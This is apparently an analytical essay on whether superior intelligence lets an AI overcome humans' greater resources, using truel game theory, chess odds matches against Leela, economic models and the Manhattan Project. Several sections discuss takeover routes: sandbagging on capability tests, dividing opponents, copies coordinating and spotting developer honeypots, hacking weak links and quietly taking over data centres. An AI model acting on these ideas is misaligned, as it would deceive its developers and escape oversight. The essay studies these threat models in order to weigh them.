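Studies of social networks also suggest that skill at choosing allies matters. Feldblum and colleagues cite earlier work at Gombe in which male chimpanzees were more likely to rise in rank if they formed coalitions with males who did not ally with each other. People who connect otherwise separate colleagues also tend to get better pay and more promotions. An AI that talked to millions of people could hold many such positions at once, although people can talk to each other and compare what it told them.

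A more serious obstacle is that allies need to believe an agent's promises. Roger Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, studied leaders who recruit supporters by promising to reward them after victory. Once in power, a leader is tempted to break these promises. Leaders whom nobody can hold to account can therefore recruit only limited support, and they do better if they give their supporters a way to act together to remove them.

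Boix and Svolik (2009) reach a related conclusion about dictators who share power with their allies through institutions such as parties and legislatures. Power-sharing works only while the allies could credibly rebel, and dictators abandon it when the balance of power shifts sharply towards them. If an AI were growing more powerful every month, its human partners would have good reason to expect it to abandon its arrangement with them too, however friendly it seemed at the start.

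An AI could get around this problem by paying in advance, or by hiring people for small tasks through ordinary contracts, as any company does. A driver who delivers a crate doesn't need to trust the sender beyond the next payment, and may not know that the crate is part of a larger plan. Some partners will also misjudge the risk, as the Tlaxcalans' neighbours arguably did. The need for credible promises is a bigger obstacle to open alliances with governments and generals, who have more to lose and more reason to ask what happens afterwards.

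### Hiding strength and dividing opponents

If people combine against whoever looks strongest, a capable agent has a reason to look weak. In *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, the mathematician Thomas Ferguson analyzes a three-person duel in which the shooter is chosen at random and the players choose their own accuracy beforehand, one after another. The first chooses 50 percent, the second 100 percent and the third just under 50 percent, which gives them about a 25, 33 and 42 percent chance of winning. Two of the three players prefer to be poor shots, and the least accurate is the most likely to win.

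Being strong but looking weak is better still. If Smith could pass as the worst shot of the three, Brown and Jones would aim at each other, and Smith's chance would rise from 29 to 62.8 percent. He would have to keep up the pretence only until his first shot, because after that he has one opponent left. Against ten opponents, he would have to keep it up even after several perfect shots.

A real AI would face a similar difficulty. People give a system money and access mainly because it has shown that it is useful, so an AI that hid its abilities would lose some of the resources it needs. It might hide only some of them, for example by showing its skill at programming but not its skill at deception. How well this worked would depend on how well its developers could test for the hidden abilities.

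An agent could also turn its opponents against each other. This would help Smith just as much as looking weak, since in both cases he benefits because Brown and Jones aim at each other. He might not even have to persuade everyone. In the original duel with a fixed order, Jones doesn't help Brown against Smith, because he prefers to let them fight and then face the survivor. Countries or companies might similarly leave the burden of opposing a dangerous AI to others.

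Strong players can also cooperate without a formal deal. Ilinskiy and colleagues add a rule to the fixed-order duel that ends the game with no winner if all three players hold their fire in succession. When the two better shots take their turns before the worst one, both can hold their fire and force him to shoot at somebody. In one such equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody gains by abandoning alone), the best shot is the most likely to survive. He gains by waiting because the worst shot picks a target at random and may kill the second-best shot for him. But the game also has the usual equilibrium, in which the two better shots fight, so an agent hoping for the better outcome would need its strongest rival to expect it too.

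People who realize that they are being divided have the same reason to refuse to turn on each other as the junta members who would be the strong man's next victims. This holds only if people can see who is causing the conflict and expect to be next. Countries that already distrust each other may find it easier to blame a familiar enemy than an AI.

### Copies as ready-made allies

An AI might avoid much of the problem of trust by cooperating with copies of itself. Even a few copies make a large difference in the random-shooter duel. Suppose two Smiths, who never shoot each other, face Brown and Jones, who still combine against the Smiths because they are the best shots. The Smiths' side wins 68 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for one Smith. With three Smiths, it wins 90 percent of the time.

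Amengual and Toral simulated this on a larger scale, with 2,500 players on a grid who never fired at their own kind. In one run with randomly chosen shooters, the perfect shots started as 30 percent of the population and eliminated everyone else. When the worst shots always fired first, the weakest group won a typical run, so loyal allies did not guarantee victory. The result also depended on the starting number of each type.

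Each extra Smith in these games has his own pistol, but copies of an AI need hardware that someone else owns. The advantage is therefore much greater for a system that companies already run in thousands of copies than for one that starts on a single machine.

It's also uncertain whether copies would have the same goals. If a system's goal was a particular state of the world, such as a theorem proved or a company destroyed, its copies could share that goal completely. But if each copy's goal was to keep itself running or to please its own user, identical copies could have opposing goals. For example, two companies in a lawsuit could each use a copy of the same model, and neither copy would help its client by making peace with the other. Different instructions, memories or further training could make copies' goals differ more.

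A copy would also need to know that another copy had not been altered, and that a message proposing a plot was not a test by the developers. It would have some advantages over human conspirators, because it could predict how an unaltered copy would reason and might reach the same plan as that copy without any messages between them. But the developers can run copies too, and could send one a convincing invitation to join a plot and watch what it did. They could also set a copy to monitor the others, though it might keep quiet if it shared the plotters' aims.

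## Chess with missing pieces

An AI with many copies brings extra helpers to a conflict as well as intelligence. Measuring how much intelligence alone helps requires contests in which skill and material vary separately. Chess allows this because a strong player can give a weaker one "odds" by starting without some of the pieces, which sets greater skill against more material in an otherwise normal game.

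### The Elo scale

Most chess organizations use a rating system designed by the physicist Arpad Elo. It predicts a player's expected score, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0. If the player's rating is A and the opponent's is B, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 200 points lower than the opponent has an expected score of 0.24, and one rated 400 points lower has about 0.09. After a game, each player's rating rises or falls according to how far the result differed from the expected score.

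The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, applied the formula to himself in 2023. He put his rating at about 1,100 and the chess program Stockfish 14's at 3,549. For a gap of 2,449 points, 10^(2449/400) is about 1.3 million, so on equal terms he could expect to score about one point in 1.3 million games. The formula is crude over such gaps, because nobody plays enough games against a far stronger opponent to check it. He suspected that his real chance was even lower, about the same as his chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

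### An amateur with an extra queen

He then removed some of Stockfish's pieces and played it at full strength.

| Stockfish starts without | Games | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 10 | 90% |
| Both bishops | 4 | 50% |
| One rook | about 50 | 2% |

He tried to avoid blunders and traded pieces whenever he could. On the usual point values, a full set of pieces and pawns is worth 39 points and a set without the queen is worth 30. If both sides lose their bishops and knights, the totals fall to 27 and 18, so a 30 percent advantage becomes a 50 percent one. Equal losses also favor the larger army in Lanchester's combat laws. Trading also leaves the engine with fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook helped him much less, because a rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game. By then Stockfish had normally won back most of the difference.

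The samples are small. Two wins in four games are compatible with a true win rate between about 7 and 93 percent. But a player who would otherwise have had almost no chance won nine of ten games, which clearly showed that a queen could outweigh an enormous gap in skill, at least against Stockfish.

titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting a superintelligent machine to an amateur playing a grandmaster (a holder of the highest chess title). Miles thought there was no point in going into the details of such a fight, since one cannot expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal replied that he could, given an extra queen. He concluded that there is always some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome. He added that a less intelligent AI that cooperated with people might therefore defeat a more intelligent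 one that did not.

### Training an engine to play from behind

Readers quickly pointed out a serious flaw in the experiment. Stockfish's developers build it to win normal games, which never start with a queen missing. One reader of *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a copy of the essay on the Alignment Forum, wanted a proper study to use engines with extra training for such games. Other readers noted that Stockfish does not account for how weak its opponent is. It selects moves as if the opponent will always make the best reply, so it does not set traps that a perfect player would see.

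Suppose an engine is a queen down and has two possible moves. The solid move gives it a 5 percent chance of winning, whatever the opponent does. The other sets a trap that wins if the opponent overlooks the only good reply and loses otherwise. An engine that assumes perfect play treats the trap as a certain loss and chooses the solid move. Against a human who would overlook the reply 30 percent of the time, the trap is six times as likely to win.

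The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine usually called Leela, have since dealt with both problems. Unfamiliar positions did matter. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the ordinary networks played worse as more pieces went missing, and seemed to play as if missing bishops were still on the board. To train new networks, the developers had Leela play with pieces missing against networks that imitate human players. In the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the engines on his home computers, says each network trained on 100,000 to 500,000 games. The odds network and the human-like one never swapped colours, so Leela learned to expect expert play from one side and human play from the other.

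The second change was to Leela's search, which repeatedly explores possible continuations and returns most often to the moves that look best for each side. A longer search therefore helps Leela find the flaws in its own traps. In *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025), the simulated opponent stops improving after a set number of visits to a position where it is to move. The search then freezes the proportions in which it has tried the opponent's replies and keeps sampling from them. It continues to look for better moves for Leela, but the simulated opponent can still make mistakes.

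Joshi compared the two methods in games without a queen against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins, ordinary search | Wins, fallible opponent assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search method, more search eventually made Leela worse at winning from behind. This is the best evidence that titotal's result depended on Stockfish's objective as well as on the missing pieces.

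The resulting style looks odd to chess players. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on the chess site Lichess, shows Leela retreating a knight to avoid a trade and choosing pawn formations that people rarely encounter. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler says that in these games, finding the best move matters much less than keeping up the tension, even if that means giving away another pawn or two. The article uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the risk of this approach. Someone who always plays paper against an opponent who favors rock will win more often than by choosing at random, but will lose once the opponent switches to scissors.

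### Leela against strong players

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the engine Komodo Dragon had earlier played three matches against grandmasters while starting without one of its knights, winning 3 games, drawing 8 and losing 10. Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match at the same speed. The table lists some of Leela's results since then. The times are the minutes each human had for the whole game plus the seconds added for each move.

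| Date | Opponent | Leela starts without | Time | Score (Leela first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5–0.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | Players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 |
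| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen (Xiong gives up a knight) | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |

Nakamura was ranked second in the world when he played his first match. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) remarked that two points out of 16 would be an achievement against a top engine with all its pieces. Other players in the world's top 50 had done even worse, scoring 4 percent in 80 games without a win (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). Nakamura expected the missing rook to make more of a difference in the second match. He won only two of the 14 games, although he moved first in eight of them (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). Nakamura and Leela also drew a match in which Leela had no queen and Nakamura had very little time.

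The event in Jerusalem was a stricter test, with long games and prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2,166, well above that of an ordinary club player. Its score of 22 out of 31, about 71 percent, corresponds to a 155-point lead under Elo's formula, so Leela performed like a player rated 2,321 with all the pieces. Many of the opponents were 12 to 23 years old and probably better than their ratings, so 2,321 may be too low. Everyone who beat Leela had an accuracy of at least 97 percent, measured by how closely their moves matched Stockfish's evaluations, and some players lost with over 90 percent.

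In March 2026 Kaufman offered 300 dollars to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games (fast games of a few minutes each) in which Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games, after which Kaufman gave players an extra second per move. Even with the extra time, it took several days and more than 400 further games before Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize, and he lost more than he won on his first day. Leela was still using a network trained for games it starts without a rook. Kaufman then opened a challenge in which Leela played without either knight, which he considered a slightly larger handicap.

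### Time to think

Benjamin is far from the strongest player in the table, but he beat Leela at knight odds while Caruana and Nakamura lost heavily. The main reason is probably that he had more time. According to Leela Chess Zero's match announcement, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), Benjamin gets an hour and Leela plays almost instantly. Humans make fewer mistakes when they have more time, but Leela doesn't benefit because its developers limit its search, so it usually moves within a second or two however long the game is.

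At rook odds, Leela performed at about 2,909 in three-minute games against players from the world's top 50, compared with 2,321 in the long games in Jerusalem. The difference of almost 600 points is a rough estimate of how much the extra time helps the human players. Even one extra second per move helps them a good deal. The players who beat Leela in the queen-for-knight challenge needed more than 70 moves on average, so the extra seconds add over a minute to a three-minute game.

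The chess programmer Christopher Whittington argued in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that blitz results prove nothing, since people blunder at that speed. Kaufman agreed that Leela's performance would be several hundred points lower in long games, but thought that a strong grandmaster playing blitz was about as good as a 2,200-rated player with half an hour. Whittington's complaint seems too strong given the games in Jerusalem, where people had ample time and still lost more than half. Leela also did not get the full benefit of its own time. Kaufman reports in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) that Leela lost the first two games of that match, which was played before Joshi's method came into use. The developers then let it search 50 percent further, and it won one of the last five games and drew the rest. Five games are too few to show that the change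 caused the improvement.

This suggests that in a conflict with an AI, people who hold most of the resources would do better in a slow, simple contest, such as deciding over several weeks whether to give a system access to a bank's computers, than in a fast and confusing one.

### How far skill can replace material

titotal's general conclusion survives, because a large enough handicap still beats Leela. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played only about 15 normal games of chess and had lost several times to the version without a queen. Against Leela without its bishops and knights, the same person won within nine games. Once Leela had only two or three pieces left, a beginner could check every threat before moving. Superior calculation is worth most when there are many possibilities to calculate.

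titotal's estimate of how much extra material a human needs to beat an engine has held up less well. In 2024 the Leela team rated the version that plays without a queen at 2,000 to 2,700 on Lichess, depending on the time allowed. titotal's Lichess rating in moderately fast games was 1,600. Even at the bottom of Leela's range, his expected score would be about 9 percent, though he had won 90 percent of his games against Stockfish. Better networks and Joshi's search have made Leela stronger since then.

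*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that Leela could improve further by studying an opponent's past games and targeting that person's habits. It currently relies on a general model of human play. The same article warns that records of public games overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning often stop or choose a harder setting, and many play as fast as Leela does when they could take more time.

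An extra queen guarantees a win with good play, so Leela can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) found that people turn a given advantage into a win less reliably than an engine of the same strength. A human who could ask Stockfish for advice would hardly ever lose with an extra queen. If people had trustworthy AI advisers, their larger resources would therefore count for much more than they do in these games.

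Practice also explains part of Leela's success. It played hundreds of thousands of games against programs that imitate human players, and its developers could watch it lose, change it and try again. A system planning a takeover could learn about people from what they have written, but it could not rehearse the takeover on them without a serious risk of being noticed. It might therefore have a much poorer model of its opponents' mistakes than Leela has.

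A chess engine can have obvious weaknesses and still win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a position where Stockfish has extra pieces but no way through the defence. A beginner can see that the position is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning. Stockfish would still be about a 100-to-1 favourite against Magnus Carlsen at his best. The essay argues from this that an AI could win a fight for control while being worse than people at some tasks. That is reasonable as long as people cannot steer the fight towards those tasks, and steering is easier for the side that starts with more material.

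### Where the world differs from chess

Chess is a narrow model of conflict, and the reader who asked for specially trained engines thought Go or the war game StarCraft would be more informative. titotal thinks most of the differences between chess and real conflict favour the more intelligent side, but some could help either side.

Both players see the whole board in chess, but real opponents can hide what they are doing, which probably helps the more intelligent side. One of titotal's readers argued that a superintelligence would not let anyone know there was a fight until it was sure of winning. But it would have to start hiding before it became that capable, while its developers could still test it.

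Chess has no equivalent of new technology, because players cannot invent pieces during a game. An AI that could design a better weapon or a cheaper factory might make its opponents' resources much less valuable. The ability to invent technology favours the more intelligent side, except where it requires slow experiments, which leave the advantage with whoever owns the laboratories.

With more than two players, the side that is better at finding allies has an advantage. Unlike chess pieces, real players can change sides, as the Aztec city of Texcoco did when it joined the siege of Tenochtitlan. But weaker players may also combine against the strongest, as in the three-way duel. Whether others join the AI or unite against it depends on whether it looks like a useful partner or a common threat.

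The lack of fixed rules helps both sides. People own the computers an AI runs on and can switch them off or destroy them, which is like being allowed to remove the opponent's king. titotal remarks that an AI would find it hard to outthink a missile flying towards its servers at 800 kilometres an hour. But the AI would not have to wait its turn, and could take thousands of actions while a committee was meeting. It could also use methods that nobody had thought to forbid.

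Another reader mentioned strategy games in which the computer gets many extra resources at higher difficulty settings, yet good human players still beat it regularly. The humans are the more intelligent side, and these games are more complex than chess, so intelligence may overcome larger handicaps in more complex settings. However, the designers want people to be able to win, and players can try again until they find the computer's weaknesses.

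Outside chess, people defending themselves against an AI might be content with a draw that left them in control. Players in the 2026 challenge found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela would usually repeat moves if it was still far behind, but these draws didn't help them win the prize.

The handicap in the strong claim is also much larger than any that Leela has faced. Even with its largest handicap, Leela keeps all its pawns and smaller pieces worth at least a rook. A program with no money, allies or machines of its own is closer to a lone king. A lone king cannot win, however well it is played, because it can't give checkmate or gain new pieces. For the strong claim to be true, the real world must differ from chess in that a mind that owns nothing can acquire resources from people who have them.

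## Economic evidence on what intelligence yields when other inputs are scarce

People can often use their intelligence to get money and equipment, whereas chess players cannot gain pieces just by thinking well. Economics can help estimate how much an intelligent agent can do before it has these resources, and how long it takes to get them. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence as one input among several, like pilots in an air force, where hiring more doesn't help if there aren't enough planes. He asks how large the returns to intelligence are, and what would limit a system that had plenty of it.

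### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects five things to limit it.

- The physical world has its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
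- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments slow things down, as the rules for clinical trials do.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei assumes that the system wants to obey the law and avoid harming people. An AI that didn't care could ignore the rules on clinical trials, but it would still face people who refused to cooperate or tried to stop it.

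Dario Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are high in some parts of biology. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Major discoveries also often come from the same few researchers, which suggests skill more than luck. He guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, but doubts that it could fit 100 years into one, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. The evidence for high returns is suggestive at best, since an idea can look obvious in hindsight and successful researchers also get better laboratories.

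Amodei's later essays focus more on danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he writes that such a country would have a "fairly good shot" at taking over the world. It would have no body, but he points out that it could build robots and that people already do a lot of work for others they have never met. This claim is consistent with his five limits, because slow experiments hold back the AI's opponents too.

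Amodei warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI could go from a toy to the full "country of geniuses" in the years it can take Congress to pass a law. Slow institutions may therefore delay people's defences as well as the AI's plans.

### What happens when one input grows

A simple model shows how much the other inputs could matter. Let I be intelligence and R everything else an agent needs, such as machines, money and helpers. Both start at 1, and so does output. If intelligence can partly make up for a lack of other inputs, output might be

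√(I·R).

A hundredfold increase in I then raises output tenfold. If the two inputs are strong complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other, output might instead be

2 / (1/I + 1/R).

Now a hundredfold increase in I raises output only to 1.98, and even unlimited intelligence cannot raise it above 2.

Both formulas belong to a family that economists describe by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The square-root formula has σ = 1 and the second has σ = 0.5. The table shows output for these and other values of σ when the two inputs have equal weight and R stays at 1.

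| σ | Output with 100 times the intelligence | Output with unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |

Suppose an AI has 100 times its opponents' intelligence but only 1 percent of their other resources. Under the square-root formula, it produces as much as they do. Under the second formula, it produces a fiftieth as much, and further gains in intelligence would not noticeably help. With no other resources, it produces nothing unless σ is above 1. The strong claim therefore holds only if intelligence can substitute unusually easily for other resources or the AI has a way to increase R.

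Someone can win a conflict while producing less than their opponent, so output is not the same as power. But weapons, persuasion campaigns and factories all require inputs, so the realistic value of σ still matters.

### Weak links in the economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model the economy as a large set of tasks, all of them necessary. The tasks that people or machines do worst are "weak links" that limit total output. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), which measures how easily one task can replace another, at 0.3. They base this on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machinery. Most of those studies find values between 0.3 and 0.7, which in the model are upper limits for σ between tasks.

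They also point to computers, whose share of US business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. We would expect this if computing power became abundant while the tasks around it did not. But those figures mostly predate the current boom in data centres, and the price of computing could also fall for other reasons.

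If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, unlimited productivity in everything that software now does would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. Unlimited productivity in all cognitive work, assumed to be a third of the economy, would raise it by less than 20 percent. Even if machines did 95 percent of all tasks with unlimited productivity, output would rise only to about 3.6 times its current level as long as people had to do the rest. These results depend heavily on σ. If it is 0.75, unlimited productivity in cognitive work would more than triple GDP.

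Jones and Tonetti then model automation as speeding up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, average income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite by about 2060, unless some tasks always need people.

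Other forecasters disagree about the speed. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take weak links. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come earlier and so predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, cite Amodei's forecast of 10 to 15 percent growth. They expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but think 4 to 5 percent growth is more realistic for the next 10 to 15 years because the economy responds with long delays.

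Estimates of σ come from a world in which people did nearly all the thinking, so they are weak evidence about minds far beyond the human range. They also concern production, and weak links can help an attacker. Jones argues in *AI and Our Economic Future* that AI's largest benefits will not come until it has automated the vast majority of weak links. But in a passage that Kling (2026) quotes in *ai links 8212026*, he adds that the risks may come sooner, because breaking one link in a chain, such as by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory, can do great damage. An agent with few resources might therefore do a lot of harm long before it could produce much. Ruling would be harder, especially for a system that relied on the same power stations and chip factories as everyone else.

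### Research that needs more than ideas

The strong claim often relies on research, because new technology could make up for missing resources. But research has become less productive per researcher. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that maintaining the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in other fields, including agriculture.

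Jones and Tonetti base the research formula in their model on those results. In the model, each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep the stock growing at the same percentage rate. A permanent hundredfold increase in research effort would eventually make the stock only about 4.6 times as large as it would otherwise have been. However, Bloom and colleagues measured the effect of adding researchers who were probably not much cleverer than their predecessors. Far better researchers might find ideas that ordinary ones would not, however many there were.

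*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a more optimistic formula, in which thinking and physical inputs can partly replace each other. Salaries make up about 70 percent of US research spending, so the formula gives thinking a weight of 0.7. A hundredfold increase in thinking alone would therefore produce 100^0.7, or about 25, times as much effective research. But that weight comes from a period when thinking was expensive. If thinking became cheap and experiments became the bottleneck, the formula would overstate the gain.

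AI research provides a more direct test, because AI companies need both researchers and computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies used much more of it per researcher. From this, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means that researchers and computing power replace each other easily.

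But the largest models also grew, so each experiment near their size needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated σ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without more experiments. They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also assumed that the companies always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. If that proportion changed over time, either estimate could be wrong.

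Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* when AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or chips. By their rough calculation, this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic researchers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, over a period in which the company's models improved by 16 points. That is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At 15 percent per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. The economists think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the return is rising and may soon reach the threshold.

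### Effects on the economy so far

AI's effect on US output is still small. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 9 November 2026) estimated that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the stock market boom. Data centres add less to GDP than they cost to build because about three quarters of the extra investment is spent on imports, which don't add to US GDP.

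These figures measure the effect of spending on AI and would be much the same if the new chips sat idle, so they are weak evidence about the returns to intelligence. AI's effect on productivity is more relevant, and Furman calls the signs of it "debatable and not large". In July he told Feng (2026), a reporter for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that AI might have added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019.

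One reason for the small effect is that many companies hardly use AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that adoption is growing quickly, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten said AI had not changed productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years.

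In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect such delays to last for decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt those products. Adoption can go only as fast as people and organizations change. They draw a comparison with electricity, which took about 40 years to make factories much more productive because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work.

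Slow adoption limits how much of the economy an AI could influence at first, which supports the input view. But an AI seeking power would not need widespread adoption if a few banks, armies or AI companies gave it wide access. Slow adoption also protects AI companies less, because they adopt AI much faster than most other organizations.

### How physicists' ideas became a bomb

The Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs, shows how much industry it can take to carry out an idea. In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, worked out in a short memorandum that a small amount of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. But uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is extremely difficult to separate from the rest.

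The first test took place in July 1945, more than five years later. At its peak in 1944, the project employed about 125,000 people, and by the end of 1945 it had cost about 2 billion dollars. More than four fifths of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced the uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, received about 4 percent. Copper was so scarce that engineers at Oak Ridge borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to wind their magnets.

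Cleverer scientists could have saved the Manhattan Project time and money, since it tried several ways of separating uranium at once because nobody knew which would work best. But they would still have needed uranium, electricity and a large plant. The basic ideas behind the bomb have been public for decades, and producing the fissile material is still the main obstacle for a country that wants one.

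The people who had the ideas behind the atomic bomb also did not control its use. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard against using the bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. The petition did not change the decision, because the government had paid for the bombs and owned them.

The project is only one case, and nuclear weapons need an unusual amount of industry. Breaking into a computer network can take little more than a laptop and a good understanding of software. A superintelligence might also find weapons that need much less material, but it would have to find them first. The bomb is a reason not to assume that every powerful idea can be carried out with few resources.

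### Getting the missing inputs

The most important reply is that R does not stay fixed. Amodei expects scarce inputs to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but thinks AI systems will increasingly find ways around them. A system could design laboratory tests that replace slow animal experiments, or help people build a bigger particle accelerator. It could also learn more from each experiment. If an AI company can draw reliable conclusions from experiments a thousandth of the full size, the same computing power is enough to run a thousand times as many.

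Intelligence can also earn money, and AI agents have already run small businesses. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data that improve the AI further. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a similar "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained acceleration in industrial growth. Delays of a few years between research and new technology would postpone, but not prevent, the surge in progress it predicts.

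Even with fast growth, an AI that starts with few resources would need time to catch up. If σ is 0.5, the AI with 1 percent of its opponents' resources would need 50 times what it has now to match their output, even with unlimited intelligence. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. At that rate, a fiftyfold increase would take about three and a half years, if the opponents' output stayed constant. But that revenue belongs to the companies, so an AI would also need to control how they spent it.

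Growth on this scale is also hard to hide. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that the AI build-out will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, more relative to the size of the economy than past railway or highway booms. People who notice such projects can sometimes stop them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

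The Manhattan Project hid a whole industry, but it had a wartime government to enforce the secrecy, and Soviet spies still got in. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that secret work was under way when American scientists stopped publishing about fission. An AI without a government's protection would probably have to keep its secret purchases small, which would keep its resources small.

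An AI that planned to take control of data centres and robots may not need to hide the build-out, because companies are building data centres and ordering robots for their own reasons. A new data centre looks the same whether or not the system inside it will follow its owners' instructions, so people could watch every stage without knowing about the AI's plan.

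## Chaos and the limits of planning

An AI that waited years for companies to build the data centres and robots it needed would have to foresee, among other things, which companies would succeed and whether its owners would replace it with a newer model. Some critics of the strong claim think no planner can see that far ahead, however intelligent, because much of the world is chaotic. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so two situations that start almost identical soon become completely different.

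### The planning horizon

Suppose a planner's picture of the present is wrong by a small amount e. If errors grow at a rate λ, the prediction for a time t from now will be wrong by about e × exp(λt). The prediction stays useful until the error reaches the largest size the planner can tolerate, E. That happens at the planning horizon,

T = (1/λ) · ln(E / e).

For example, if errors double every day and the planner can tolerate an error a thousand times larger than the initial one, the horizon is about ten days. Halving the initial error adds one day, and making it a thousand times smaller adds only about ten.

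How far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted depends far more on how fast errors grow than on how precisely the system is measured. Errors in the positions of the inner planets take roughly five million years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead even though the Solar System is chaotic.

### Twelve bounces

Jeffrey Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, calculates the horizon for a simplified game of pinball. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. The ball bounces from disk to disk without friction, and the player tries to keep it between them as long as possible.

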